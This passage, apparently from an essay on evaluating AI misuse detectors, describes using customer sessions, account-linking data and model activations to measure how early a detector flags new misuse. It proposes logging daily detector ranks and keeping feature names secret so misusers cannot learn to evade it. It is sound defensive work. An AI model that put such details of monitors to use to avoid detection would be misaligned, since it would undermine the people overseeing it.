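Outside researchers can run parts of this test on public benchmarks, but only an AI company has real customers' sessions, both routine and very strange, in their natural proportions. It also has the payment and connection data that link accounts, and investigation records of when staff first recognised each kind of misuse and what led them to it. Only the company that runs a closed model can record its activations. Information about permissions also matters. Wang and colleagues made it one of their ten criteria for comparing ways of logging agents, separate from the agent's identity.

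A company that has deleted the text of past sessions cannot run this test on them, but it can prepare for a later test. Each day it could run the detector and the methods it is compared with on that day's sessions, and store only the scores, ranks and account identifiers. When investigators recognise a new kind of misuse months later, they can look up when the accounts involved first reached the top 200 under each method. The stored ranks would not show whether a reviewer would have understood those sessions, but the company could estimate that from planted cases.

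A company could publish the results without revealing anything about its customers by listing only the number of families tested, how many each method exposed, and how long each took. It could keep the names of the detector's features secret, so that misusers learn as little as possible about how to avoid it.
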